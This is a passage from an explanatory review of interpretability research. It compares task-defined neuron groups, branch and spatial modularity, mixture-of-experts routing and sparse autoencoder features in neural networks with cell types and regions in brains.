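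Some results suggest that format isn't the whole explanation. The formal tasks include sums in digits, sums in words, logic puzzles and Python code, yet this domain had the highest internal overlap. Physical reasoning had the highest overlap with other domains, perhaps partly because it shares a template with social tasks. Researchers could settle the question by putting all 46 tasks into one format.

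Bhandari and colleagues used only multiple-choice questions, so differences in format could not have separated the skills, but the shared format may have made the skills look more alike. Their comparison with randomly pruned models shows that the choice of dataset affects the result, but not whether skills or vocabulary are responsible. Yu and colleagues compared their modules with those from other clustering methods, but all of these methods could rely on the same differences in vocabulary.

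### Groups found without a list of tasks

Shilov and colleagues, who found the six "an" neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, did not choose the behaviours in advance. They scored each neuron's influence on a prompt by

|h × ∂ log p / ∂h|

where h is its activation and p is the probability of the model's preferred next token. They kept the five highest-scoring neurons in each layer and linked pairs that appeared together much more often than their individual frequencies would predict. The Leiden algorithm, which also grouped cells in the mouse atlas, then divided the neurons into communities at six levels of detail. The team kept communities of up to 128 neurons.

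They tested the communities on ten million new prompts, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how much an intervention changes the model's predictions:

KL = Σ p log(p / q)

where p and q are a token's probabilities before and after the intervention, and the sum covers all possible next tokens. If the model was originally certain of one token, a KL of 0.7 means that its probability has fallen to about 50 per cent, and 0.2 means that it has fallen to about 82 per cent. To count as an explanation for a prompt, a community had to pass three tests in the same set of layers:

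- **Necessity.** Switching off the community gives a KL of at least 0.7.
- **Sufficiency.** Switching off all the other MLP neurons in those layers gives a KL of at most 0.2.
- **Layer necessity.** Switching off the community and the other neurons together gives a KL of at least 0.7.

In the last two tests, the team left on a few neurons that are influential for more than a fifth of all prompts. Without the test of layer necessity, any group could appear sufficient in a layer that doesn't matter for the prompt.

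At least one community passed in at least one layer for 10.3 per cent of the new prompts, in at least four layers for 8.7 per cent, and in at least twelve for 3.3 per cent. Communities of no more than 16 neurons were enough for 6.7 per cent of prompts. Even for these prompts the explanation is partial, because the attention heads and the neurons in all other layers keep working.

As a control, the team shuffled neurons between communities within each layer, keeping every community the same size. In a smaller run on one million prompts, the real communities explained 9.9 per cent of test prompts, while the shuffled ones explained 2.9 per cent. Communities built from neurons selected by activity alone, without gradients, explained only 2.5 to 2.7 per cent, no better than the shuffled ones. This casts some doubt on modules based on activity alone, although the modules that Yu and colleagues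 looked for were far larger and served a different purpose.

The communities bear little resemblance to human cognitive domains. A language model sorted 5,281 of them by apparent function. It put 42.3 per cent under common phrases and 19.5 per cent under suppressing a particular word. Only 2.9 per cent had grammatical functions, but these covered 15.3 per cent of the prompts that the sorted communities explained. Retrieval and computation made up 3.7 per cent. Shilov and colleagues warn that some labels may be wrong or too broad.

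This doesn't contradict the results from the 46 tasks, because a set of more than a thousand neurons for physical reasoning could contain many small groups that each promote a phrase or suppress a word. Nobody has compared the two kinds of group in one model. The search also examined only the last token of each prompt, so it would miss groups whose neurons work at several positions, as some reasoning might require.

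Groups also differ in how much they depend on single neurons. The "an" group still works if any one neuron is removed, even L14:11888, which can produce most of the group's effect alone. In a group that copies names from earlier in the text, removing one neuron raised the KL divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

### Functional modules against the three tests

Functional modules fail the readability test because researchers have to run a task or examine the model's predictions to find them. None of the four language-model studies tested whether a program could find the physical-reasoning neurons of a new model from its weights alone. Cortical areas passed a similar test without task data.

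The evidence on recurrence is more encouraging. Han and colleagues ranked pairs of tasks by how many neurons they share and compared the rankings between models. The average Kendall correlation was 0.70, so two models agree about 85 per cent of the time on which of two task pairs overlaps more. The pattern of relations between tasks recurs across models, but the team did not match individual neurons. The six models come from four families, so some are closely related. Shilov and colleagues studied only one model, and none of the four studies compared models that differ only in their random seed.

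A researcher who has the list of neurons can easily target them, and the side effects can be small. Changing the language neurons lowered accuracy on other kinds of task by less than half a point.

Anyone with a new model can rerun the 46 tasks to find its physical-reasoning neurons, much as neuroscientists locate a person's language areas with a short task in a scanner. Because the neurons are selected using these tasks, their effect on the same tasks is unsurprising. It is more informative that neurons selected with one task also affect different tasks in the same domain. The location of the neurons is also informative, because the tasks did not determine it. Language neurons were common in both early and later layers, while neurons for the three kinds of reasoning were largely absent from the early layers.

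## Networks designed or trained to have regions

The design of an ordinary language model doesn't reserve a place for physical-reasoning neurons, so researchers have to find them by running the model on tasks. Designers can instead divide a network before training and see whether each part develops its own function. They have tried separate branches, neurons with assigned positions in space, and blocks called experts that each process only some of the tokens.

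### Branches in image networks

A branch is a sequence of layers that runs alongside others and exchanges no information with them until their outputs join. In *Branch Specialization* (2021), Chelsea Voss and colleagues asked whether artificial networks have anything like a heart or a brain region. Until then, the team had mostly studied single neurons and their connections.

The earliest example the team knew of was AlexNet. Its designers split the first two layers into two branches so that they could train it on two graphics processors. In the first layer, filters for black-and-white stripes and edges formed in one branch and filters for broad patches of colour formed in the other, although nobody had specified this division.

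InceptionV1 has nine blocks with four branches each. The smallest branches usually have the largest filters, which cover 5 by 5 positions. In one layer, all 30 neurons for curves, circles, spirals and similar shapes are in the 5×5 branch, which has 96 of the layer's 480 neurons. If neurons were assigned to branches at random, each would have a one in five chance of being there, and the chance of all 30 being there would be about 0.2³⁰, or 10⁻²¹. Voss and colleagues give the odds as less than 1 in 10²⁰. In a neighbouring layer, all nine neurons that distinguish black-and-white from colour are in a 5×5 branch, which has 32 of the layer's 256 neurons.

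The team calculated these odds after noticing the pattern, which normally makes such figures unreliable, but 10²⁰ is so large that chance remains an unlikely explanation. Filter size is a more serious concern, since large filters may suit curves. Voss and colleagues reply that the two layers contain similar features, yet the 5×5 branch specialises in colour in one layer and in curves in the other. Size alone therefore can't explain the specialisation, though it may contribute.

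They suspect a feedback loop. If one branch happens to start with slightly more curve detectors in its first layer, its second layer can combine them into circles, which other branches can't do without access to those detectors. Training then favours more curve detectors in the first layer, since the second layer uses them. The team offers this as an intuition and did not test it directly.

The paper also tested whether the division exists without branches. The researchers took the absolute values of the weights between the first two convolutional layers of InceptionV1, which have no branches, and applied singular value decomposition, a method that finds the main patterns in a table of numbers. The strongest pattern separated colour filters from black-and-white ones, and the next seemed to follow frequency, meaning how fine the stripes are. If branches form along patterns that already exist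 without them, a network with more than two branches should also divide by frequency. A small network with four branches roughly did. One branch had high-frequency black-and-white filters, another had mostly middle-frequency black-and-white filters, and the other two had colour filters of middle and low frequency.

The colour division reappears when researchers retrain AlexNet, split the early layers of other designs, or train on photographs of places instead of objects. This is stronger evidence of recurrence than exists for most of the groups researchers have found by searching. But AlexNet's two branches have the same design, so swapping them, like swapping two neurons, doesn't change what the network computes. A label such as "branch 1" therefore doesn't identify the branch with the colour filters. InceptionV1's 5×5 branches are easier to identify because no other branch in the block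 has filters of that size. The evidence that they keep their functions is weaker, though, because Voss and colleagues carefully characterised only one curve branch, although they often saw others elsewhere.

In a comment published with the article, Matthew Nolan and Ian Hawes, neuroscientists at the University of Edinburgh, write that many of their colleagues would expect each area of the cortex to need its own developmental mechanisms to specialise. Here the branches specialised without any branch-specific rules. Nolan and Hawes infer that the mechanisms that separate pathways, such as the visual streams for identifying and locating objects, may be critical. This would explain how separate regions acquire different functions, but not why a given function ends up in the same place in every animal. AlexNet's interchangeable branches have no counterpart to the chemical signals that distinguish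 one end of an embryo from the other.

Explicit branches had become less common by 2021. Voss and colleagues argue that residual networks have branches implicitly, because each block adds its output to a shared sum. In very deep residual networks, such as ResNet-152, they usually see blocks specialise.

### Making long connections expensive

A long nerve fibre takes up energy and space and delays the signal, so neurons that communicate a lot benefit from being close together. Artificial neurons have no such cost, and shuffling a layer changes neither the error nor the usual penalties on weights. Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, conjecture that this is why artificial networks are less modular than brains. Their method, brain-inspired modular training, gives every neuron a position and minimises

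prediction error + λ (Σ d|w| + Σ y|b|)

where w is a weight, b is a neuron's constant and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The length of a connection is d = A|x₁ − x₂| + y, where x₁ and x₂ are the two neurons' positions within their layers and y is the spacing between layers. If A is 0, distance within a layer doesn't matter and only the size of the weights counts. The clusterability regulariser that Filan and colleagues tried also rewards groups, but it gives them no location.

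If two layers each have neurons at positions 0 and 1, with A = 1 and y = 0.1, a connection straight across has length 0.1 and a diagonal one has length 1.1. When the diagonal weights are 0.9 and the straight ones 0.1, the penalty is 2 × 0.9 × 1.1 + 2 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 2.00. If the two neurons in the second layer swap places and keep their connections, the strong weights run straight across and the penalty falls to 0.40, but the network still computes the same function. Training by small steps rarely finds such swaps, so the algorithm periodically looks for ones that lower the penalty.

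In one experiment, the network had to learn two formulas that used different inputs. Training produced two separate modules, one for each formula. Patil and colleagues had also used a task with two independent parts, but their test detected no such division in the weights of ordinary networks with two or three hidden layers.

Another network learned addition modulo 59, where the answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by 59. It formed three parallel modules, and removing any one cut its accuracy from 100 per cent to between 15 and 34 per cent. Each module therefore probably supplies only part of the evidence for the answer. Liu and colleagues compare this to majority voting, but if each voter were reliable, the remaining two should still produce the right answer.

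On the addition task, different seeds produced different arrangements of modules, usually with an odd number of them. Even random changes to the starting weights with a standard deviation of one millionth noticeably altered the later layers, although the modules mostly stayed in the same positions. The penalty depends only on distances, so it encourages related neurons to be neighbours but does not assign any function to the left or right side.

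### Modules that control movement

Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025), in *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, extended this approach to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from rewards. Their agents moved through small grids, either to reach a goal while avoiding moving obstacles or to find the right key. The networks that chose the moves had two hidden layers of 32 neurons. The penalty was

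λ Σ log(1 + (d − d₀)|w|)

where d₀ adjusts how much length matters compared with size. The logarithm favours a few large weights over many small ones. If d − d₀ is 1, one weight of 2 costs log 3 = 1.10, while two weights of 1 cost 2 log 2 = 1.39.

As the penalty increased, the networks separated into one module for each axis of movement. The team found the modules automatically by running a standard community-detection algorithm, then merging neighbouring groups whenever this improved the sum of two scores. One score measures how little weight crosses between modules, and the other measures how well the modules match groups of neurons with correlated activity.

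The team then disabled one module at a time by setting all its weights and constants to −50. In one agent that moved in three dimensions, disabling a module reduced forward and backward moves by 83 per cent. In an agent that searched for keys, disabling a module reduced up and down moves by 95 per cent. With a weaker penalty, the modules were less separate. Disabling one reduced up and down moves by 91 per cent, but disabling the other reduced left and right moves by only 42 per cent.

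At the penalty where modules appeared, the average success rate fell by 11.4 per cent on the flat obstacle course, 12.5 per cent on the three-dimensional one and 0.8 per cent on the key task. The networks had roughly 90 per cent fewer weights, or even fewer, so some of the lost performance may come from removing connections rather than from arranging them.

These modules come close to passing the readability test because their inputs and outputs already have names. If a module connects only to the vertical coordinates and the up and down actions, a program can label it from the wiring without running the agent. This wouldn't work deep inside a language model, where most neurons are far from any input or output with a fixed meaning. The method doesn't always produce several modules. An agent trained on the video game Pong, which needed to move along only one axis, formed a single module. Its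 sparse wiring showed that the agent relied on the opponent's position, which would be a weakness against an opponent that moved differently.

### Recurrent networks with a layout

Liu, Khona and colleagues point out in *Growing Brains in Recurrent Neural Networks for Multiple Cognitive Tasks* that recurrent networks trained on many cognitive tasks without any spatial layout develop clusters of neurons for shared subtasks, but that the neurons in a cluster have no common location.

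In 2023, Jascha Achterberg and colleagues placed a recurrent network in space and penalised the length of its connections. According to Soligo and colleagues, the network learned a task that required one step of inference, formed clusters and became more energy-efficient. In a follow-up, *Spatial embedding promotes a specific form of modularity with low entropy*, Sheeran and Ham (2024) report that such networks develop a narrower range of wiring patterns than ordinary ones, and that these patterns are easy to interpret from the spatial constraints. This held both for networks whose neurons fire in spikes and for those with continuous activity.

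A real brain's geometry may add something that an arbitrary layout doesn't. *Geometric constraints and cognitive inputs jointly shape emergent brain dynamics and topology* describes recurrent networks whose units have the positions of actual brain regions. Only networks with the regions in their true spatial arrangement predicted activity in human brain scans. A designer could give every such network the same map, so a unit's position would at least identify a corresponding unit after retraining, though that unit might not do the same job.

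### Maps of faces, nouns and verbs

Another approach doesn't penalise long connections. It trains neighbouring units to respond alike. Margalit, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *A Unifying Framework for Functional Organization*, applied it to ResNet-18, an image network. They placed the units of each convolutional layer on a simulated sheet of cortex, with units that respond to nearby parts of an image close together. Training minimised

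task loss + α Σ SL

where SL is a spatial loss for each layer. In a language model based on the same idea, Rathi, Mehrer and colleagues (2024), in *TopoLM*, define it as

SL = ½ [1 − corr(r, 1/D)]

Here r is the list of correlations between the activities of each pair of units, and 1/D is the list of inverse distances between the units in each pair. SL is 0 if the two lists match perfectly and 1 if they are exactly opposed.

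The image network developed several features of primate visual cortex. In an early layer, the stripe angle that units preferred changed gradually across the sheet and formed pinwheels, which are points where all the preferred angles meet. There were 2.0 to 2.3 pinwheels per standard unit of area, depending on the seed, compared with about 3.1 in macaques and 0.2 to 0.8 in networks without the spatial loss. A later layer had patches for faces, bodies, written characters and places, similar in number and size to those in people. It also had patches for objects, which the human scans did not show.

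Margalit and colleagues found that the training objective affected whether patches formed. Their network learned from unlabelled images. When they instead trained it to classify labelled images, with the same spatial loss, the later layer formed no patches. The successful networks also had shorter estimated wiring between layers, even though the loss did not include wiring length.

Across seeds, the maps were about equally smooth, and units for faces tended to overlap with units for bodies but not with those for places, as in the human brain. This pattern of overlap is better evidence that the same arrangement recurs than a count of patches would be. But the spatial loss doesn't assign faces a location, so researchers label "the face patch" by its function after showing the network pictures. The fixed link between the sheet and the image might still favour some locations over others.

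Rathi and colleagues used a language model about the size of GPT-2 small and arranged the 784 outputs of each attention and MLP block on a 28-by-28 grid. These outputs are what the block adds to the residual stream, so the neurons inside the MLP block have no positions. They also shuffled the grid separately for each layer, because training otherwise lowered the loss by copying one pattern through the whole network. A location on one layer's map therefore has no particular relation to the same location on the next layer's map.

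After training on ten billion tokens, units that preferred nouns clustered together, as did units that preferred verbs. Moran's I measures this clustering and is 1 if neighbours are alike, about 0 if the arrangement is random and −1 if neighbours are opposites. It was 0.48 with the spatial loss and 0.11 without. Blurring the maps to imitate a brain scanner raised these values to 0.81 and 0.60, so the unblurred comparison is more informative. The clustering was strong for concrete words (0.80) and weak for abstract ones (0.23), in line with a brain-imaging study that found separate noun and verb responses only for concrete words.

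*Topoformer* (2025) describes a different method, in which units in the attention blocks connect only to nearby units. The researchers scaled this method up to a BERT model, an older kind of transformer that fills in missing words. Rathi and colleagues found areas for language in that model but no significant noun and verb clusters. They suspect this is partly because only its attention blocks have a layout.

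The table compares ordinary networks with versions that have positions.

| Network | Measure | Ordinary | With positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit classifier with a wiring penalty | Accuracy | 98.5% | 98.0% |
| Image network on a simulated cortex | Object recognition accuracy | 48.5% | 43.9% |
| Language model on grids | Loss on new text (lower is better) | 2.966 | 3.075 |
| Language model on grids | Grammar test (BLiMP) | 0.76 | 0.71 |
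| Language model on grids | Language understanding test (GLUE) | 0.65 | 0.68 |

The drops in performance are modest, and on GLUE the spatial loss may have improved results by reducing overfitting. But a company training a frontier model is unlikely to accept a drop of several points to get a readable map. All these methods remain research tools, and the published tests involve networks far smaller than current language models.

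### How mixture-of-experts models divide the work

Many large language models have built-in divisions, because dividing an MLP block reduces the computation needed to run the model. In a mixture-of-experts model, several smaller blocks called experts replace the single MLP block in a layer. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, for example, has about 35 billion weights but uses only about 3 billion for each token. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and recent DeepSeek and GLM models also have experts.

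A small matrix R, the router, chooses the experts. It multiplies a token's vector x to give each expert a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities g that add up to 1. The layer keeps the k most probable experts and returns

output = Σ gᵢ(x) Eᵢ(x)

where Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i. If four experts have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05 and k is 2, the result is 0.5E₁ + 0.3E₂. Developers usually add a load-balancing loss that spreads tokens evenly, because the router otherwise tends to use only a few experts.

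An expert's index is as arbitrary as a neuron's, because reordering the experts and the rows of R together leaves the sum unchanged. But the boundaries between experts are part of the design, so anyone can list the neurons in expert 3 and switch them all off without first searching for clusters.

Researchers have struggled to find experts that specialize by subject, such as one for medicine and another for mathematics. In 2025, work on the open model OLMoE reported that experts preferred certain domains, but other studies concluded that the router responds mainly to the token itself or to grammar.

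Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, argue that an expert covers many narrow, largely unrelated subjects. They used a sparse autoencoder to re-express each model's activations as learned features and, for each expert, picked the 20 features that best predicted when the router would choose it. They grouped written descriptions of the features by meaning into about 50 clusters. An expert's 20 features fell into an average of 11.3 clusters in a layer of gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in a layer of OLMoE. The features of an expert with a single domain should all fall into one cluster, while random assignment would spread them across about 16.6.

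The result is evidence against narrow topic experts, but predicting a single cluster is probably too strict. With 50 clusters, a broad subject such as medicine could easily fill several, for instance one for anatomy and another for diseases. The averages are also below the random figure, so an expert's features are somewhat thematically related, as Lasy and colleagues acknowledge.

They give two reasons why unrelated subjects might share an expert. Subjects that rarely occur together interfere with each other less, as in the superposition hypothesis for neurons. Load balancing could also lead to sharing. If a training batch consists mostly of medical text, the load-balancing loss is still lower when the tokens are spread over all the experts, which discourages the formation of a single medical expert.

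Descriptions built from these features predicted an expert's use better than descriptions built from the tokens it received (scores of 0.49 and 0.30, respectively, in gpt-oss-20b). Token identity therefore explains some of an expert's use, but far from all of it.

Other divisions are easier to see. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) describes experts as specialists in narrow operations, often within one domain. In its examples, experts in early layers handle parts of words, those in middle layers syntax, those in deeper layers domain knowledge and those in late layers formatting. One expert in layer 4 of OLMoE handles patent and legal citations. *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026) compared how strongly routers favoured each expert for Hebrew and for English. In a Qwen model, 56.2 per cent of experts had a measurable preference for one language, compared with about a quarter in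 a Nemotron model. The extent of specialisation thus depends on both the model and the kind of category researchers look for.

### Specialised neurons inside mixed experts

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, offer a way to reconcile the topic and token accounts. They looked at the neurons inside the experts of six models and scored each neuron on a collection of text by

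importance = √(Σ (p × h)²) × ‖w‖

where p is the router's weight for the neuron's expert, h is the neuron's activation, ‖w‖ is the length of its output vector, and the sum covers all tokens. The score measures how much the neuron adds to the layer's output, so a neuron in an expert that the router never chooses scores 0.

The text covered chat, mathematics, medicine, Chinese and code. For each kind of text, the team took the top 6.25 per cent of neurons in every layer. Two samples of the same kind shared 58 to 74 per cent of their top neurons, while samples of different kinds shared 15 to 24 per cent. Random sets would share about 6 per cent. Ablation showed that the models rely on these neurons.

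Some of the agreement could arise because the router sends similar texts to the same experts. To check this, the team calculated the overlap expected if each expert kept the same number of top neurons but those neurons were chosen at random. The real overlap was 22 to 40 percentage points higher on average, depending on the model. Similar texts therefore rely on many of the same neurons inside an expert, as well as on the same experts.

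The top neurons for a given domain were spread unevenly over many experts. Between 13 and 23 per cent of experts had significantly more than their share of the neurons that were important for only one domain, and these experts held 66 to 83 per cent of such neurons. On new text, the router also sent them more tokens from that domain. The same experts still served other domains, so researchers who look only at whole experts may find no clear topic.

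Multiple-choice and free-text versions of the same kind of content shared only 35 per cent of their top neurons on average, while two samples in the same format shared more than 60 per cent. A set of neurons that appears specific to medicine may therefore partly reflect how the questions were written.

Zhou and colleagues also followed several open models through training. During pretraining, the importance of individual neurons kept changing even when the ranking of experts looked stable. The median rank correlation for neurons between neighbouring checkpoints was 0.84 to 0.94. It rose to at least 0.997 after pretraining, as developers turned the model into an assistant. Like other fine-tuned models, the assistant therefore keeps most of its important neurons in the same positions as in the base model. To compare models trained from different random seeds, a researcher would have to match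 the experts first and then the neurons inside them.

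## Dictionary features as substitutes for cell types

All the groups described so far consist of neurons or of larger parts, such as experts and attention heads. If one neuron does several unrelated jobs, every group that contains it includes all of those jobs. Dictionary learning describes a layer's activity in terms of learned directions instead of individual neurons, and each direction can involve many neurons.

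### Why researchers looked beyond neurons

Early interpretability researchers studied single neurons, partly because neuroscientists had long treated the neuron as the basic unit of the nervous system. According to Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, they moved on because so many neurons turned out to be polysemantic. Attention heads had the same problem, and whole layers were too coarse. (Some researchers now think the field gave up on neurons too early.)

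Principal component analysis, which biologists use to compress gene counts, can find patterns spread over many neurons. But it can't find more patterns than there are neurons, and under the superposition hypothesis, a network represents more concepts than it has neurons. Researchers therefore wanted a method that could find more directions than a layer has dimensions.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network that does this. It takes a vector of activations x from one place in a model, such as the residual stream after a certain layer. Its first half, the encoder, computes

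f = ReLU(W_e(x − b_d) + b_e)

and its second half, the decoder, tries to rebuild x from the result:

x̂ = W_d f + b_d

The vector f has one number for each feature, and there are usually many more features than coordinates in x. Each column of the matrix W_d is the direction of one feature. The vectors b_d and b_e are constants. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁

where the first term is the reconstruction error and ‖f‖₁ is the sum of the feature activations. The second term makes activity costly, so most features stay at 0 for any given token. Researchers fix the length of each direction at 1, because training could otherwise lower the penalty by shrinking f and lengthening the directions to compensate.

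### Three concepts in two neurons

Suppose a layer has two neurons, whose activations can be negative, and the network reads texts about music, law or cooking. It represents the three topics with directions 120 degrees apart:

- music: (1, 0)
- law: (−0.5, 0.866)
- cooking: (−0.5, −0.866)

The first neuron responds to all three topics and the second to two of them, so both are polysemantic.

An SAE can describe these three concepts from the activity of only two neurons by using three features, with the directions above in both its encoder and its decoder and all constants at 0. A text about law at strength 2 gives x = (−1, 1.732). The encoder multiplies x by each direction and gets −1, 2 and −1. ReLU sets the negative numbers to 0, which leaves f = (0, 2, 0), and the decoder returns 2 × (−0.5, 0.866) = (−1, 1.732).

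Other dictionaries could also rebuild x. For example, a dictionary with features pointing both ways along each neuron's axis would use two activations, 1 and 1.732. These sum to 2.732, compared with 2 for the single law feature, so the penalty favours the directions that match the concepts.

This works only if the concepts rarely occur together. If a text has music at strength 2 and law at strength 1, then x = (1.5, 0.866) and the encoder outputs 1.5, 0 and −1.5. The SAE detects music at 1.5 instead of 2 and misses law.

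The penalty also makes activations too small. For the law text, the best value of f minimises (2 − f)² + λf, which gives f = 2 − λ/2 instead of 2. A TopK SAE avoids this by dropping the penalty and computing

f = TopK(W_e(x − b_d) + b_e)

where TopK keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to 0. The drawback is that every token gets k features, however simple or complicated it is.

### From directions to a public catalogue

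Sparse dictionaries come partly from brain research. In 1997 Bruno Olshausen and David Field considered whether the primary visual cortex uses a sparse code. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) traces the use of sparse autoencoders on language models to two 2023 papers, one of them by Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic. Bricken's team conjectured that a large enough dictionary might contain a model's "true features". In 2024 Adly Templeton and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, and a team at OpenAI built a dictionary of 16 million features for GPT-4.

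A newly trained feature is only a number and a direction. To label it, researchers collect the texts that activate it most strongly and ask a language model what those texts have in common. They can then test the model's description by checking whether it is enough to tell texts that activate the feature from texts that don't. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) reports an average score of 0.72 for its descriptions, where 1 is perfect.

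Neuronpedia publishes a dashboard for each feature, showing which tokens activate it and which tokens it promotes or suppresses. Gemma Scope, from Google DeepMind, is a public collection of SAEs for the Gemma 2 language models, so anyone can look up the same features.

A sensible description is only weak evidence that a feature is a natural unit. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev et al., 2026) cites an experiment in which SAE features had plausible descriptions even in transformers with random weights, which had learned nothing.

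### How features compare with cell types

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) and a cell atlas both turn a huge set of measurements into a catalogue. The table shows their similarities and differences.

| | Cell types | Dictionary features |
|---|---|---|
| Measurements | Gene counts from separate cells | Activations from one place in a model |
| Units in the catalogue | Groups of cells | Directions that can each involve many neurons |
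| Membership | Each cell belongs to one type at a given level | Each token activates several features, and each neuron contributes to many |
| Choice of resolution | Thresholds for splitting clusters | Number of features and degree of sparsity |
| Names | Marker genes, often with a location | Descriptions of the text that activates the feature |
| Evidence for the grouping | Mostly separate from neural activity | Neural activity alone |
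| Intervention | Cre lines and viruses, difficult for the finest types | Adding or removing a direction in software |

Cell types and SAE features differ most in the evidence used to identify them. Biologists can measure which genes a cell expresses without recording its activity, whereas an SAE finds features from activity alone. As with neurons matched by activity, researchers then need separate evidence, such as a feature's effect on the model's output. A standard SAE learns only to reconstruct activations and has no information about how the model uses them, so if removing a feature changes the output as its description suggests, the result is new evidence for that description.

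### One model, two seeds

Researchers can train two SAEs on the same language model from different random weights and compare their features. Matching these features should be easier than matching neurons across separately trained language models, because both SAEs reconstruct the same activity. Paulo and Belrose also gave both SAEs the same text in the same order.

The features have no fixed order, so the team paired them with the Hungarian algorithm, once by encoder weights and once by decoder directions. A feature counted as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 (1 means two vectors point the same way, and 0 means they are at right angles). Shared features made up 42 per cent of the roughly 33,000 features in SAEs for one MLP block of Pythia-160m, and 30 per cent of the roughly 131,000 in SAEs for Llama 3 8B. When the team compared nine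 SAEs for the smaller model, about 35 per cent of the features in one SAE appeared in none of the others.

Many of the unshared features were meaningful. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87. The feature it was paired with in the other SAE fired on characters inside longer words. Someone who trained only that other SAE might never have found the first feature. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE provides a useful way to divide up a model's activity, not a complete list of the features the model uses.

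Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reply that much of the instability comes from poor choices in training. They measured the average similarity of all n matched pairs,

(1/n) Σ |cos(aᵢ, bⱼ)|

where aᵢ and bⱼ are the directions of two paired features. TopK SAEs for Pythia-160m reached 0.80. This doesn't contradict the 42 per cent, because an average similarity is not the same as the share of pairs above a threshold. Song and colleagues also picked the training settings that gave the most consistent results, and their SAEs had half as many features. Paulo and Belrose had already found that smaller dictionaries agree better.

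Similar directions tended to have similar meanings. About 83 per cent of the pairs had a similarity above 0.58. A language model rated how close the descriptions were in meaning, giving a sample of these pairs 8.3 out of 10 and the worst-matched pairs 1.7. Common features were also more consistent than rare ones, with an average similarity of 0.96 for the most frequent group and 0.51 for the rarest.

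Song and colleagues then tested SAEs on artificial data made from 80 known directions. An SAE with 160 features recovered those directions with a similarity of 0.95, but two such SAEs had a similarity of only 0.77 to each other. Because the SAEs had more features than there were directions, each run learned different near-copies of the same directions. Two SAEs can therefore differ even when a correct set of features exists and both come close to it.

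### Which features come back

Gerasimov and colleagues measured the stability of individual features. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. For each feature in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a close match. On average, about 75 per cent did. Most features recurred in nearly every run, a smaller group recurred in almost none, and few were in between.

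Switching off the unstable features had little effect on the reconstruction or on GPT-2's predictions, while switching off the stable ones did much more damage. The team switched off four unstable features for every stable one to compensate for the unstable ones firing less often. The word "substring" appeared in 39 per cent of the descriptions of unstable features and 11 per cent of those of stable ones.

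Although the unstable features had no individual counterparts in other runs, together they covered much the same region of the activation space in each run.

The team also collected features from several SAEs, removed near-duplicates and kept the ones that recurred most often. After brief retraining, this consensus dictionary reconstructed GPT-2's activations about as well as an ordinary SAE. Pooling runs is a practical way to get a more stable set of features, although training even one large SAE already takes a lot of compute.

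It may take less computation to use a single SAE to predict which of its features will recur. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) did this in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* with six simple statistics, such as how often a feature fires and how closely its direction resembles those of its ten nearest neighbours. Given one stable and one unstable feature, the prediction ranked them correctly about 87 per cent of the time. Resemblance to neighbours was the best single predictor. Features in crowded regions recurred more often than isolated ones, the opposite of what the team had expected.

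In the same study, the stability of features varied with the number active per token. With 64 active, 64 per cent of the features were stable across three runs, compared with 56 per cent with 128 and only 3 per cent with 256. A claim that SAE features are "stable" or "unstable" means little unless it specifies such settings. A public catalogue could still report a stability score for each feature, as the mouse atlas reports how many animals contributed to each cluster.

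### Larger dictionaries split and recombine features

Bricken's team found a feature for base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits. In a larger SAE, the feature split into three: one for letters, one for digits and one for encoded text. If larger dictionaries only split features in this way, they would provide a finer level of the same hierarchy, like the clusters inside each subclass of the mouse atlas.

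Leask and colleagues tested this by moving features from a larger SAE into a smaller one. If the reconstruction improves, the feature adds information that the smaller SAE lacked. If it gets worse, the smaller SAE already had the information and now counts it twice. They used GPT-2 small SAEs with 768 to 98,304 features and two Gemma 2 SAEs.

The larger dictionaries contained both features for information the smaller ones had missed and narrower versions of features the smaller ones already had. Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest GPT-2 dictionary, 657 had no close counterpart among the 768 in the smallest. One of them fired on the phrase "make sure". The smaller sparse autoencoder reconstructed activations especially badly on text where that feature was active, so it had missed the information rather than represented it with a broader feature.

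Some features in the larger dictionaries resembled several smaller-dictionary features at once. The sparsity penalty can explain this, though simple splitting can't. Suppose a model represents "blue" and "square" as two directions at right angles, and both are present at strength 1. Two separate features add 1 + 1 = 2 to the penalty. A single "blue square" feature, pointing halfway between them, reconstructs the same vector with an activation of √2, so it adds only about 1.41. Three colours and three shapes need only six basic features, but an SAE with a large enough dictionary can lower its penalty by learning all nine combinations.

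Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second SAE on the feature directions of the first. It described each of 49,152 directions as a sum of about four more basic ones. It broke the feature for Albert Einstein into directions for scientists, famous people, German, astronomy and words beginning with a capital E, among others. Given such a breakdown, the language model GPT-4o-mini picked the right feature out of five 73 per cent of the time. The breakdowns accounted for only 55 per cent of the variation in the directions.

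Adding detail to a cell atlas divides existing groups into smaller ones, but in a larger sparse autoencoder (SAE), a basic feature may remain, split or become part of several combined features. Leask and colleagues found no SAE size at which the list of features is unique, complete and made of indivisible parts, and they advise researchers to choose a size that suits their task.

### A feature that skips some words

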